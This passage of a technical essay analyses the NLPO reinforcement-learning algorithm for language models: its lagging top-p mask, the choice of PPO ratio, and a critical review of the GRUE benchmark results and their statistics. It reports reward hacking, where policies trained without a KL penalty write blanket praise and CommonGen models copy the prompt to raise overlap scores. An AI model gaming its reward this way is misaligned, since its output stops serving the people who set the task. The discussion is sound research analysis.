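$$\delta_t = \hat R_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$
5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.
6. Train the value network to predict the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each position.
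7. After every $N$ iterations, copy the policy's weights into the masking policy.

The formula in the fourth step is generalized advantage estimation, a standard part of PPO. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the credit a token receives for rewards that come long after it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than on the value network. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally used $\gamma = 0.95$. At that setting, the reward for a finished fifty-token text counts in full at the last token and at about 8 per cent at the first. They report that $\gamma = 1$ made the language less natural on the film-review task with both PPO and NLPO.

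An implementation of NLPO should depart from the published pseudocode in a few places. The line for collecting rollouts uses the masking policy, which could suggest that this older copy of the policy generates the text. The paper's prose and the project's web page, RL4LMs' *Natural Language Policy Optimization*, both describe the current policy sampling within the copy's top-p set. The penalty's sign is also reversed. The paper defines the KL term as $\log \pi_0 - \log \pi_\theta$ and subtracts it from the reward, which would increase the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model. The value network's printed target is the reward at a single position, but the advantage formula needs a prediction of all future reward.

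### How the mask falls behind the policy

Immediately after a refresh, the masking policy and the current policy are identical, so the kept mass is at least $p$ at every position. That guarantee lapses with the next update. Suppose the copy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.55, 0.37, 0.05 and 0.03. With $p = 0.9$, the first two tokens are enough, because they total 0.92. Some iterations later, the current policy gives the same four tokens 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05:

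| Token | Masking policy | Current policy | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.429 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |

The old mask keeps only 0.70 of the current policy's probability. The third token is now a plausible choice, but the policy can't sample it at this position until the next refresh. The copy will then have the current policy's probabilities, and top-p at 0.9 will keep three tokens with a total probability of 0.95.

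The third token's probability could rise without the token being sampled because all positions share network weights. If the policy learns to use a word in one context, the word often becomes more probable in similar contexts, including some where the mask excludes it. So NLPO can readmit a token that an earlier mask removed, but only if training at other positions, or an update that doesn't use the mask, raises the token's probability first.

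The kept mass has no lower limit between refreshes. If the current policy had moved to 0.02, 0.02, 0.93 and 0.03, the mask would keep 0.04 of its probability, and the sampler would choose evenly between two tokens that the unmasked policy would rarely choose. The interval $N$ therefore matters as much as $p$. The mask's age rises from zero for the first batch after a refresh to $N-1$ iterations for the last batch before the next one, although Ramamurthy and colleagues describe the mask as coming from the policy of μ iterations ago. Recording the average kept mass in every iteration shows how far the policy has moved beyond its mask, and an engineer can shorten the interval if the kept mass falls well below $p$.

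The lag also distorts the KL penalty. In the first interval, the masking policy is still the starting model, so the copy's probabilities in the example are also those of $\pi_0$. The current policy's true KL divergence from them is 0.24 nats. PPO normally estimates the divergence by averaging $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_0$ over the sampled tokens. Here the sampler draws only the first two tokens, both of which have become less probable, and the average is −0.27. The penalty has turned into a small bonus at a position where the policy has moved away from the starting model. In general, the average over masked samples is

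$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_0(v)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0) + \log \pi_\theta(S)$$

The last term is negative whenever the kept mass is below 1. The bonus is negligible if the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is small. The larger risk comes from the usual practice of raising $\beta$ during training when the measured divergence exceeds a target and lowering it when the divergence falls short. An underestimate would weaken the penalty just when the policy has moved furthest. Both networks output probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so an implementer can avoid the problem by computing the divergence exactly, as a sum over all tokens.

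### Which probabilities enter the PPO ratio

Another gap in the pseudocode affects the update. The PPO ratio is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_m}(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta_m$ denotes the weights at the start of the iteration. Neither probability includes the mask, although the mask restricted which tokens could be sampled. Read literally, the pseudocode describes Huang and Ontañón's naive masking, which applies the mask when sampling but not when computing the gradient.

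Two other ratios are possible. One uses the masked probability in both numerator and denominator, which gives a renormalized learner. The other uses it only in the denominator, as in Martin and colleagues' attempt to train a policy that could work without its mask. To compare the three, suppose the sampler draws the first token and a gradient step moves the current policy's probabilities from 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.44, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.05. The kept mass rises from 0.70 to 0.73.

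| Numerator and denominator | Ratio before the step | Ratio after the step | Update directly changes excluded tokens' logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unrestricted (the printed formula) | 1 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Both masked | 1 | 1.05 | No |
| Unrestricted over masked | 0.70 | 0.77 | Yes |

The printed formula includes the first token's whole rise in probability, from 0.40 to 0.44. Part of that rise came from the third token, which the mask excluded, so the masked ratio reflects only the first token's gain relative to the second. The choice of ratio therefore changes both the direction of the update and the point at which PPO clips it.

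Ramamurthy and colleagues released their code as *RL4LMs*, an Allen Institute for AI library for reinforcement learning on language models. It adapts PPO and other algorithms from stable-baselines3, a general reinforcement-learning library, and provides "maskable" versions of its policies for NLPO. According to its documentation, RL4LMs stores a mask for every position in its rollout buffer, alongside the sampled token and that token's original log-probability. Mask replay also requires the learner to apply the stored mask when it recomputes the log-probability during the update.

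The documentation doesn't establish whether the library takes that second step. It lists the modules for maskable policies and probability distributions without describing them, and the home page of the RL4LMs documentation has an unresolved to-do note about the algorithms not being shown. A stored mask would be of little use if the update ignored it, which is some reason to think the library reapplies it. But this evidence is weak because the buffer's code is adapted from stable-baselines3's, and the mask may have been carried over from a general design for games. The code's helper functions still get a list of illegal actions from the environment, as they would in a game.

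The ablation on film reviews gives some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Ramamurthy and colleagues included a run with $p = 0.1$. At that setting, the mask keeps a single token wherever the copy's most likely token has a probability of at least 0.1. A renormalized learner assigns this token a probability of exactly 1 whatever its weights are, so the policy gradient at that position is zero. The trained model still produced more positive reviews than the untrained model. But at some positions the copy's distribution is flat enough for the mask to keep several tokens, and learning at those positions may account for the gain.

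An engineer can check how an implementation computes the probability ratios by examining the first batch before the weights change, with dropout off. If each ratio equals the total probability of the kept tokens, the code divides an unrestricted probability by a masked one. If every ratio is 1, the two probabilities are either both masked or both unrestricted. The gradient of the policy loss with respect to the logits at one position distinguishes these two cases. For excluded tokens, it is zero if the learner applies the mask and generally nonzero if it doesn't.

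Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also has to be off for the whole run. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that training often diverged with it on. With dropout, the learner's recomputed probability differs from the original even when the weights are the same, so the ratio varies for reasons unrelated to the update. Under NLPO, dropout in the masking policy would also make the set of kept tokens random.

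### Settings for p, the interval and the rollouts

The standard threshold on the film-review task was $p = 0.9$. Ramamurthy and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, which produced less positive reviews. They conclude that performance rises and then falls as $p$ increases. They suggest other sources for the mask, including top-k, beam search (which extends several candidate texts in parallel) and rules written by an expert, but they found that top-p worked best.

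What a given $N$ means in practice depends on the size of an iteration. The main example in allenai's instructions uses PPO to train T5 to summarize news articles, with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, as the reward. It gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parallel environments | 10 |
| Tokens per environment in each iteration | 512 |
| Batch size for one gradient step | 64 tokens |
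| Passes over each iteration's data | 5 |
| Iterations | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 |
| Initial KL coefficient | 0.001 |
| Target KL divergence | 0.2 |
| Rollout sampling | Top-k, k = 50 |
| Evaluation sampling | No top-k, temperature 0.7 |

Each iteration collects 5,120 tokens, or about 50 to 100 summaries, and then takes 400 gradient steps. If NLPO ran with the same settings and refreshed its copy every ten iterations, the mask would come from weights up to 3,600 gradient steps old. A full mask has one entry for each of the 32,000 tokens in T5's vocabulary, so the masks for one iteration contain about 164 million entries, or 164 megabytes at one byte each. That is manageable for T5 but grows quickly with longer responses and larger vocabularies. Storing only the IDs of the kept tokens would take far less space.

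The rollouts in this example already use top-k sampling with k = 50, although the algorithm is plain PPO. An engineer who adds NLPO's mask has to decide how to combine the two restrictions. If the program applies the copy's mask first and then keeps the 50 most likely remaining tokens, at least one token always survives. If it computes both sets separately and keeps only the tokens in both, the result can be empty when the copy and the current policy disagree.

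The example also samples differently in training and evaluation, although Ramamurthy and colleagues found it critical to use the same method in both, particularly for machine translation. Otherwise, a model earned high rewards in training but scored poorly in tests. This mismatch is especially serious for NLPO because the algorithm returns the unrestricted policy. If the mask kept exactly 0.9 of the probability at each position, a fifty-token response sampled without it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing only tokens the mask allows. Nearly every test response would then include a kind of choice that the policy could not make in training. Applying top-p sampling at 0.9 to the finished policy approximates the training conditions without requiring a second model.

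### Why the mask might help

Ramamurthy and colleagues give two reasons for the design. First, they hypothesize that the size of the vocabulary makes training unstable. This argument is still common. *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens as a particular difficulty, and restricts the policy to a subset of likely tokens.

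The length of the token list is a poor measure of the difficulty, however. A fluent model gives most of those 50,000 tokens almost no probability. If its entropy at some position is 3 nats, its uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about twenty equally likely tokens, however long the list is. A random policy like TrufLL's does choose among thousands of equally likely tokens, but NLPO starts from a pretrained model. In the summarization example, top-k reduces the options from 32,000 tokens to 50 before any NLPO mask applies. If the number of available tokens were the main cause of instability, plain PPO with that setting should already be mostly free of it. The results for different thresholds also fit this hypothesis badly, since the smallest sets did not give the best scores. The unreliability of the tail is a better argument for the mask than the number of tokens in it.

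The second reason is that the mask carries more information about the task than the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model, which was not trained on the reward. The masking policy includes all the training up to the last refresh, so it can exclude tokens that are fluent in general but wrong for the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues think this is the main cause of the improvement they observed over PPO.

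This argument applies only after the first refresh, because the masking policy and the starting model are identical until then. Each refresh also copies the policy's faults along with its improvements, so once the policy has begun to exploit a flaw in the reward function, the next refresh builds that behavior into the mask. Because the mask moves with the policy, it can slow the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far the policy eventually goes. NLPO therefore still needs the KL penalty, which resists that movement because its reference point never changes.

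### Limiting cases

At $p = 1$, the mask keeps the whole vocabulary and NLPO becomes PPO, with any other truncation the PPO configuration includes. As $p$ approaches zero, the mask keeps only the copy's most probable token at each position. The current policy then has no influence over the text, and every rollout from the same prompt is identical until the copy's next refresh.

With a refresh interval of $N = 1$, the copy matches the current policy at the start of each batch, so NLPO is PPO with ordinary top-p sampling and doesn't need the second model. If the copy is never refreshed, the mask always comes from the starting model, and NLPO resembles TrufLL. Comparing $N = 1$ with a longer interval at the same $p$ therefore directly tests whether an old copy makes a better mask than the policy's own probabilities.

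The starting model matters in every version except $p = 1$, because it supplies the first mask. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that if this model has no knowledge of the task's language, the mask will eliminate the wrong tokens. Suppose the task is to write a sentence that uses the words "dog", "frisbee" and "catch", and the right first word is "A". An untrained T5 might put 0.94 of its probability on repeating words from the prompt and only 0.02 on "A". Plain PPO would draw "A" about once in fifty attempts, and could then reward it. NLPO with $p = 0.9$ would never draw it, and refreshing the mask wouldn't help unless the probability of "A" had already risen for some other reason.

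Ramamurthy and colleagues did see models repeat parts of the input on this task, CommonGen, and on ToTTo, where a model describes highlighted cells of a table. They attribute the repetition to a KL penalty toward a starting model that was bad at the task, so the repetition doesn't show the effect of the mask alone. Supervised training on example answers before reinforcement learning addresses both problems by giving the penalty a better reference model and making suitable tokens probable enough for the first mask to keep them.

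## NLPO compared with PPO and supervised training on GRUE

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested NLPO on their own benchmark, the General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation (GRUE), which has seven text-generation tasks. A model trains on a single reward, but the final test scores it on several metrics, so a model that has merely learned to exploit its reward should do badly on the other metrics.

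| Task | What the model writes | Task metrics | Naturalness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A positive continuation of a film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
| CommonGen | A sentence that uses a given set of words | Overlap with reference sentences, share of the words used | SPICE |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A summary of a news article | Overlap, factual consistency | BERTScore |
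| ToTTo | A description of highlighted table cells | SacreBLEU, PARENT | BLEURT |
| WMT-16 | A German translation of English text | Overlap, edit distance | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | Overlap | BERTScore |
| DailyDialog | The next reply in a conversation | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore |

The overlap metrics, such as ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, count words and phrases that the output shares with human-written references. BERTScore and BLEURT use neural networks to estimate how close in meaning the output is to a reference, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the two texts mention.

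The IMDB experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the other six tasks used T5-base with 220 million. Ramamurthy and colleagues compared five ways of training each model: supervised training on example outputs, PPO, NLPO, and supervised training followed by PPO or NLPO (which they call a warm start). They also tested each model without this training, using a suitable prompt. They averaged results over several random seeds (five for IMDB).

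On CommonGen and CNN/Daily Mail, PPO's rollouts used top-k sampling, as NLPO's did, so PPO was not an unrestricted baseline. Those experiments measure the effect of adding NLPO's mask to top-k sampling, but they can't show whether restricting the vocabulary helps in the first place.

### Film reviews

In the IMDB task, the model receives up to 64 tokens of a review and adds 48 more, which should be positive even if the review began with a complaint. The reward comes from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The supervised baseline trained only on positive reviews. In the table, ± gives the standard deviation over five runs. Higher sentiment and lower perplexity are better.

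| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 ± 0.006 | 32.2 ± 0.1 |
| Supervised | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 35.5 ± 0.1 |
| PPO | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 ± 0.2 |
| NLPO | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 ± 0.3 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 35.0 ± 0.3 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 ± 0.014 | 34.8 ± 0.3 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 ± 1.8 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 ± 0.029 | 41.4 ± 1.8 |

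The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. For PPO and NLPO it is 0.012, which is larger than the 0.009 gap in sentiment between them. After a warm start, PPO leads by 0.006, with a standard error of 0.009. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. PPO's lead over supervised training is eleven standard errors, so reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised training on this task.

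The reinforcement-learning models beat supervised training partly because they were trained on the same kind of classifier that later scored them. Their win is more convincing in a second experiment, where Ramamurthy and colleagues trained the reward classifier on only 2,000 labeled reviews. PPO and NLPO still reached 0.598 and 0.599, while supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews reached 0.539. Labeling a review is also less work than writing one, so on this task money was better spent on a reward function than on examples.

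### The threshold and the refresh interval

NLPO compares more favorably with PPO in the experiments on NLPO's own settings. With its standard settings, NLPO scores 0.637 in sentiment with a perplexity of 32.7, while PPO scores 0.605 with a perplexity of 33.5. The sentiment gap is 2.7 standard errors, which is significant at the 5 per cent level.

NLPO has two scores on IMDB that differ by 0.026, about three times its lead over PPO in the main results. The settings were probably different. The published settings for IMDB are a discount factor of 0.99 and a refresh every 5 iterations, while the higher score used a discount factor of 0.95 and a refresh every 20. PPO's score barely changed between the two sets of experiments.

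| Threshold p | Refresh interval N | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.579 ± 0.021 | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.588 ± 0.019 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.588 ± 0.010 | 32.4 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.619 ± 0.013 | 32.4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 32.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.594 ± 0.018 | 32.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.622 ± 0.014 | 32.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.603 ± 0.015 | 33.4 |
| PPO | – | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 33.5 |

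Sentiment scores never fall as the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The claim that performance eventually declines as the mask loosens therefore depends on treating PPO as the case $p = 1$, which relies on the same PPO scores whose difference from NLPO's is in doubt. The evidence that strict masks do worse is much stronger, since sentiment rises by almost seven standard errors between 0.5 and 0.9.

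The most interesting evidence for NLPO comes from varying the refresh interval $N$. Each run had 50 iterations, collecting 1,280 tokens per iteration and 64,000 in total. If the interval counts these iterations, then with $N = 50$ the mask came from the starting model throughout training. With $N = 1$, NLPO is just PPO with top-p sampling. Both extremes scored about the same as PPO, and $N = 20$ beat each of them by roughly four standard errors. This is what one would expect if a mask works best when it comes from an earlier version of the policy that has already learned something about the task.

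The score of 0.637 is the best of eight settings, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well its setting performs. The runs were also short, since 64,000 tokens amount to about 1,300 continuations of 48 tokens each.

### Removing the KL penalty

NLPO's mask did not prevent reward hacking when the KL penalty was switched off, which is where any protection from the mask alone should have been clearest. Both NLPO and PPO reached very high sentiment by writing praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of what the review had said before. NLPO's advantages of 0.020 in sentiment and 0.5 in perplexity are both smaller than their standard errors.

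Removing the penalty also made the text less varied and less coherent. Distinct word pairs, as a share of all word pairs, fell from 0.278 to 0.197 for PPO and from 0.286 to 0.201 for NLPO. Human ratings of coherence, out of 5, fell from 3.46 to 3.16 for PPO and from 3.49 to 3.16 for NLPO.

With the penalty in place and a weaker reward classifier, there was a difference:

| Reviews used to train the reward | PPO sentiment | NLPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO perplexity |
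|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 35.9 ± 1.4 | 33.5 ± 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.593 | 0.617 | 36.0 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 0.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.605 | 0.637 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 32.7 ± 0.6 |

With 2,000 reviews, NLPO's text was more natural by 3.7 standard errors at the same sentiment. Perhaps the mask blocks some of the odd wording that a poor classifier scores highly. But NLPO did not keep the text natural in every difficult setting. When Ramamurthy and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, perplexity rose to 43.7 with NLPO and 41.0 with PPO.

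### CommonGen

CommonGen was the hardest task for a model without supervised training. Because copying the prompt earned a good overlap score, Ramamurthy and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward whenever phrases from the prompt appeared in the output. They didn't need this penalty when the model had supervised training first.

They trained separate models on six rewards: two versions of ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr, SPICE, and SPIDEr, which combines CIDEr and SPICE. The automatic scores below are averages over the six. The last two columns are human ratings out of 5.

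| Training | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Words used | Coherence | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 6.2 | 91% | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| PPO | 0.33 | 7.8 | 79% | 2.84 | 3.03 |
| NLPO | 0.29 | 6.0 | 66% | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Supervised | 0.44 | 16.4 | 94% | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.45 | 16.1 | 97% | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.45 | 16.1 | 96% | 4.25 | 4.16 |

Without a warm start, NLPO did worse than PPO on every measure in the table, and raters could not reliably tell its sentences from the untrained model's. Given the words "apron", "cut", "hat", "kitchen" and "sausage", PPO produced "sausage in the kitchen on an apron", and NLPO produced "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". NLPO's CIDEr score was higher than PPO's under only one of the six rewards, METEOR. With SPIDEr as the reward, NLPO's CIDEr score was 4.4 and PPO's was 9.2, with standard deviations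 below 1.

This result is consistent with the warning that a mask from a model that hasn't learned the task removes the wrong tokens, but it doesn't prove it, because the KL penalty also pulled both policies toward that model. PPO had the same penalty and the same top-k rollouts, though, so the mask is the likely cause of the difference between NLPO and PPO.

A warm start removed the difference and changed the kind of mistake the models made. The supervised model wrote "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen", which leaves out the hat. After further training with NLPO, the model wrote "A man cuts sausage in a hat on an apron in the kitchen". Reinforcement learning raised the share of required words used but lowered SPICE slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, and raters preferred the sentences from the model trained only with supervision.

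The CommonGen experiments also used different decoding methods in training and testing, although Ramamurthy and colleagues call it critical to keep them the same. The rollouts used top-k sampling, and the test used beam search with five beams. This mismatch applied to both PPO and NLPO, so it doesn't obviously favor either, but it may have lowered the scores of both.

In another CommonGen experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on human choices within 417 pairs of sentences. They then trained one language model on METEOR plus the reward model's score, and another on METEOR alone. Raters chose the sentence from the model with the combined reward 682 times and the other model's sentence 587 times. A modest amount of human feedback was evidently useful, but this comparison of rewards doesn't show whether the mask helps.

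### Summarization and the other tasks

The rewards for CNN/Daily Mail were ROUGE-1, an average of ROUGE scores, and METEOR. The automatic scores are again averages over the rewards. A model measures factual consistency by checking whether the article supports the summary.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Factual consistency | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.993 | – | – |
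| Human-written | – | – | – | 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Untrained model | 0.372 | 0.256 | 0.654 | 3.73 | 3.69 |
| PPO | 0.405 | 0.282 | 0.590 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| NLPO | 0.404 | 0.280 | 0.600 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Supervised | 0.411 | 0.309 | 0.654 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.423 | 0.297 | 0.725 | 4.21 | 3.97 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.425 | 0.300 | 0.742 | 4.30 | 3.98 |

Ramamurthy and colleagues write that reinforcement learning tends to beat supervised training on summarization, but their results support this only when the model has a warm start. Without one, PPO and NLPO fall behind supervised training on all five measures in the table, although they match it on some others, such as ROUGE-2.

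NLPO's best result here is factual consistency after a warm start, where it leads PPO by 0.015 to 0.018 under each of the three rewards. A lead under all three is encouraging, but the published scores have no standard deviations, and runs seem to have varied a good deal. Under the averaged ROUGE reward with top-k at 50, NLPO's validation ROUGE-1 was 0.400 with a refresh interval of 10, 0.349 with 20, and 0.393 with 30. The drop at 20 is more likely the result of one bad run than a smooth effect of the interval, and at about 0.05 it is many times larger than the ROUGE-1 differences between PPO and NLPO in the table.

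CommonGen, ToTTo and NarrativeQA needed a warm start. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on automatic metrics on every task except DailyDialog, where the supervised model was weak and plain reinforcement learning did better. On ToTTo, the T5 model that had supervised training and then NLPO outscored every entry on the public leaderboard at the time, including supervised models with three billion parameters or more.

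Ramamurthy and colleagues classify IMDB and CommonGen as easily hackable and the other five tasks, including ToTTo, as not. ToTTo's classification is questionable, since they also describe models copying parts of its input and elsewhere call the task prone to reward hacking.

### What the human raters preferred

Raters judged the output for five tasks: IMDB, CommonGen, ToTTo, DailyDialog and CNN/Daily Mail. Three people scored each text for fluency or coherence and for how well it did the task. From these ratings Ramamurthy and colleagues derive an overall ranking:

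1. Supervised training, then NLPO
2. Supervised training alone, equal to or better than supervised training followed by PPO
3. NLPO alone, equal to or better than PPO alone
4. The untrained model

The results behind this ranking differ greatly between tasks. On CommonGen, NLPO alone came last, 0.85 points behind PPO in coherence. On IMDB, raters gave PPO 3.58 for positive sentiment and NLPO 3.61, which is no real difference. The untrained model scored highest for coherence on that task.

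The ratings were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. It was 0.002 for ratings of common sense in sentences from the model trained with NLPO after a warm start. In the summarization study, raters didn't have to read the whole article, and they scored the human-written summaries below those from most of the trained models.

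There is also a problem with the published significance tests. Ramamurthy and colleagues used Tukey's test, which compares many averages at once. When every method has the same number of ratings, as here, equal gaps must have equal p-values, and larger gaps must have smaller ones. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the methods were equally good.) These are some of the values for summarization:

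| Comparison | Measure | Gap | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised + NLPO and supervised | Coherence | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| PPO and human-written | Coherence | 0.053 | 0.900 |
| Supervised + NLPO and supervised + PPO | Quality | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| NLPO and supervised | Quality | 0.160 | 0.754 |

These figures can't all be right. With 150 ratings per method, a gap of 0.013 could give $p = 0.009$ only if the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.04 on a five-point scale. Similar anomalies appear for IMDB and CommonGen, and several concern the most important comparison here, NLPO against PPO after a warm start.

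After a warm start, NLPO's average scores were higher than PPO's on both measures in all three of these studies, by 0.01 to 0.14 points, which may reflect a small but real advantage. However, gaps of this size are well within the noise. On CommonGen, the same test gave a p-value of 0.601 for a coherence gap of 0.14 between the purely supervised model and the one then trained with NLPO.

### Is NLPO better and more stable than PPO?

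In their summary of GRUE, Ramamurthy and colleagues report that, after a warm start, NLPO beats PPO on all seven tasks by automatic metrics and on all five tasks rated by people. They say statistical analysis supports every entry. From this summary alone, NLPO appears to be reliably better.

The detailed scores are less one-sided. On IMDB, after a warm start, PPO has higher sentiment scores and NLPO has lower perplexity, but neither gap is much larger than the noise. On CommonGen, both methods do best with METEOR as the reward, and with that reward PPO leads narrowly on all eight test metrics. Its CIDEr score, for example, is 16.80, compared with 16.57 for NLPO. Summarization is the only task where NLPO has an advantage that recurs across rewards, and that advantage is limited to factual consistency.

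The fairness of the comparison depends on how well each method was tuned. On IMDB, NLPO used the learning rate, clipping range and KL target from the best PPO model, which if anything favors PPO, but NLPO then had two more settings to adjust. On CNN/Daily Mail, PPO's result for each reward is the better of two configurations, with top-k at 50 or 100. NLPO's is the best of six, because each value of k was combined with three refresh intervals.

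A method given more runs tends to get a higher best score, even if it is no better. If the configurations made no difference and scores were normally distributed, NLPO's best of six runs would on average exceed PPO's best of two by 0.7 standard deviations on the validation data. That could account for much of a small lead. Giving PPO six runs as well, with other learning rates or KL targets, would have removed this doubt.

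"Stable" could mean that results vary less between random seeds. With five seeds per method, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other to pass the 5 per cent test. For sentiment on IMDB, only one pair passes, and it favors PPO: after a warm start and without the KL penalty, the standard deviation was 0.004 for PPO and 0.042 for NLPO. For perplexity, several pairs pass, but they point in both directions:

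| IMDB setting | PPO, standard deviation of perplexity | NLPO, standard deviation of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| KL target 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 0.92 | 5.14 |
| Reward trained on 2,000 reviews | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| Reward trained on 10,000 reviews | 2.18 | 0.35 |

NLPO was steadier than PPO with a weak reward classifier, but less steady with a tight KL target or a low discount factor. Ramamurthy and colleagues also see lower perplexity and steadier training for NLPO in the learning curves at higher KL targets. At the highest finite target, 0.1, the two methods ended training with the same perplexity. This evidence is not enough to show that NLPO is more stable in general.

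### Evidence since 2022

All of these results are from 2022, on models with 117 or 220 million parameters. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested min-p pruning on a model more than sixty times as large as T5-base. Their results suggest that masking can still help counter numerical mismatch at that scale, but they don't show whether a lagging top-p mask helps.

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), which uses paraphrases to uncover edge cases, discusses NLPO and PPO in an appendix. It cites the original NLPO paper for the argument that large vocabularies make training unstable and that masking helps, but it reports no new scores for either method. This shows interest in NLPO but is not a replication.

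Ramamurthy and colleagues left REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping, out of their baselines because earlier work had found PPO strictly superior. Lambert now names REINFORCE alongside PPO and GRPO as the algorithms that popularized reinforcement learning for language models, so beating PPO alone would be weaker evidence for a method today than it was in 2022.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which is typical of the newer comparisons, covers reasoning tasks. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. Larger groups of responses per prompt made training more stable and more accurate, while raising the KL coefficient had no consistent effect. DAPO scored best with one of its components, dynamic sampling, switched off. A component that its inventors found useful may well not help in other experiments, which is a good reason to test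 NLPO's mask in the same way.

Such a test would use the same number of tuning runs for both methods and include PPO with the full vocabulary and PPO with ordinary top-p sampling. It would also need many more seeds. Given the variation seen on IMDB, detecting a true sentiment gap of 0.009 four times out of five would take about 65 runs per method.

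## Constrained decoding with grammars and schemas during rollouts

Top-p and NLPO both use a model's probabilities to choose which tokens to keep. When the output has to be JSON, a database query or a call to a software tool, constrained decoding can use formal rules instead. At each position, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, masks the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. The output is always valid unless it reaches the length limit before it is complete.

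Engineers mostly use constrained decoding on finished models. Lambert notes that production systems often use it to enforce valid JSON, and that inference engines such as vLLM offer it for open models. The same engines generate training rollouts, so engineers can use it during training too.

### From a schema to a mask

Constrained decoding starts with a grammar or with a schema that lists the fields an object must have and the type of each value. vLLM's introduction to structured decoding explains that a program can turn the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and use the current state to filter out invalid tokens. Brackets nested to any depth require a parser that also tracks which ones are still open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that takes the text so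 far and returns the allowed next tokens, from which any sampling method can choose.

Suppose a schema requires a single field, `urgent`, whose value must be true or false, and the grammar allows one space after the colon. The model might write the object in five tokens, followed by its end-of-text marker:

| Text so far | Token chosen | Other legal tokens | Some masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
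| (nothing) | `{"` | `{` | `The`, `Sure`, `[` |
| `{"` | `urgent` | `u`, `ur` | `priority`, `}` |
| `{"urgent` | `":` | `"` | `ly`, `}` |
| `{"urgent":` | ` true` | ` false`, `true`, `t` | ` yes`, ` "`, ` 1` |
| `{"urgent": true` | `}` | none | `,`, ` because` |
| `{"urgent": true}` | end of text | none | everything else |

The model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols. A JSON parser treats an opening brace as one symbol and a quoted field name as another, but the token `{"` contains the brace and the start of the name, while `ur` is only a fragment of the name. The program enforcing the grammar therefore has to check whether each vocabulary token's characters can legally continue the text, even if they end in the middle of a symbol.

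A cruder program might accept only tokens that fit within a single symbol. It would forbid `{"` and `":` and force the model to write the same object in smaller tokens, in a sequence it may rarely have seen in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment between tokens and grammar symbols can significantly reduce accuracy, and introduced DOMINO, a decoding method that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's usual tokens. In a training run, the cruder program would also cause the optimizer to reinforce the unusual token sequence whenever the answer earned a reward.

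### Legality instead of likelihood

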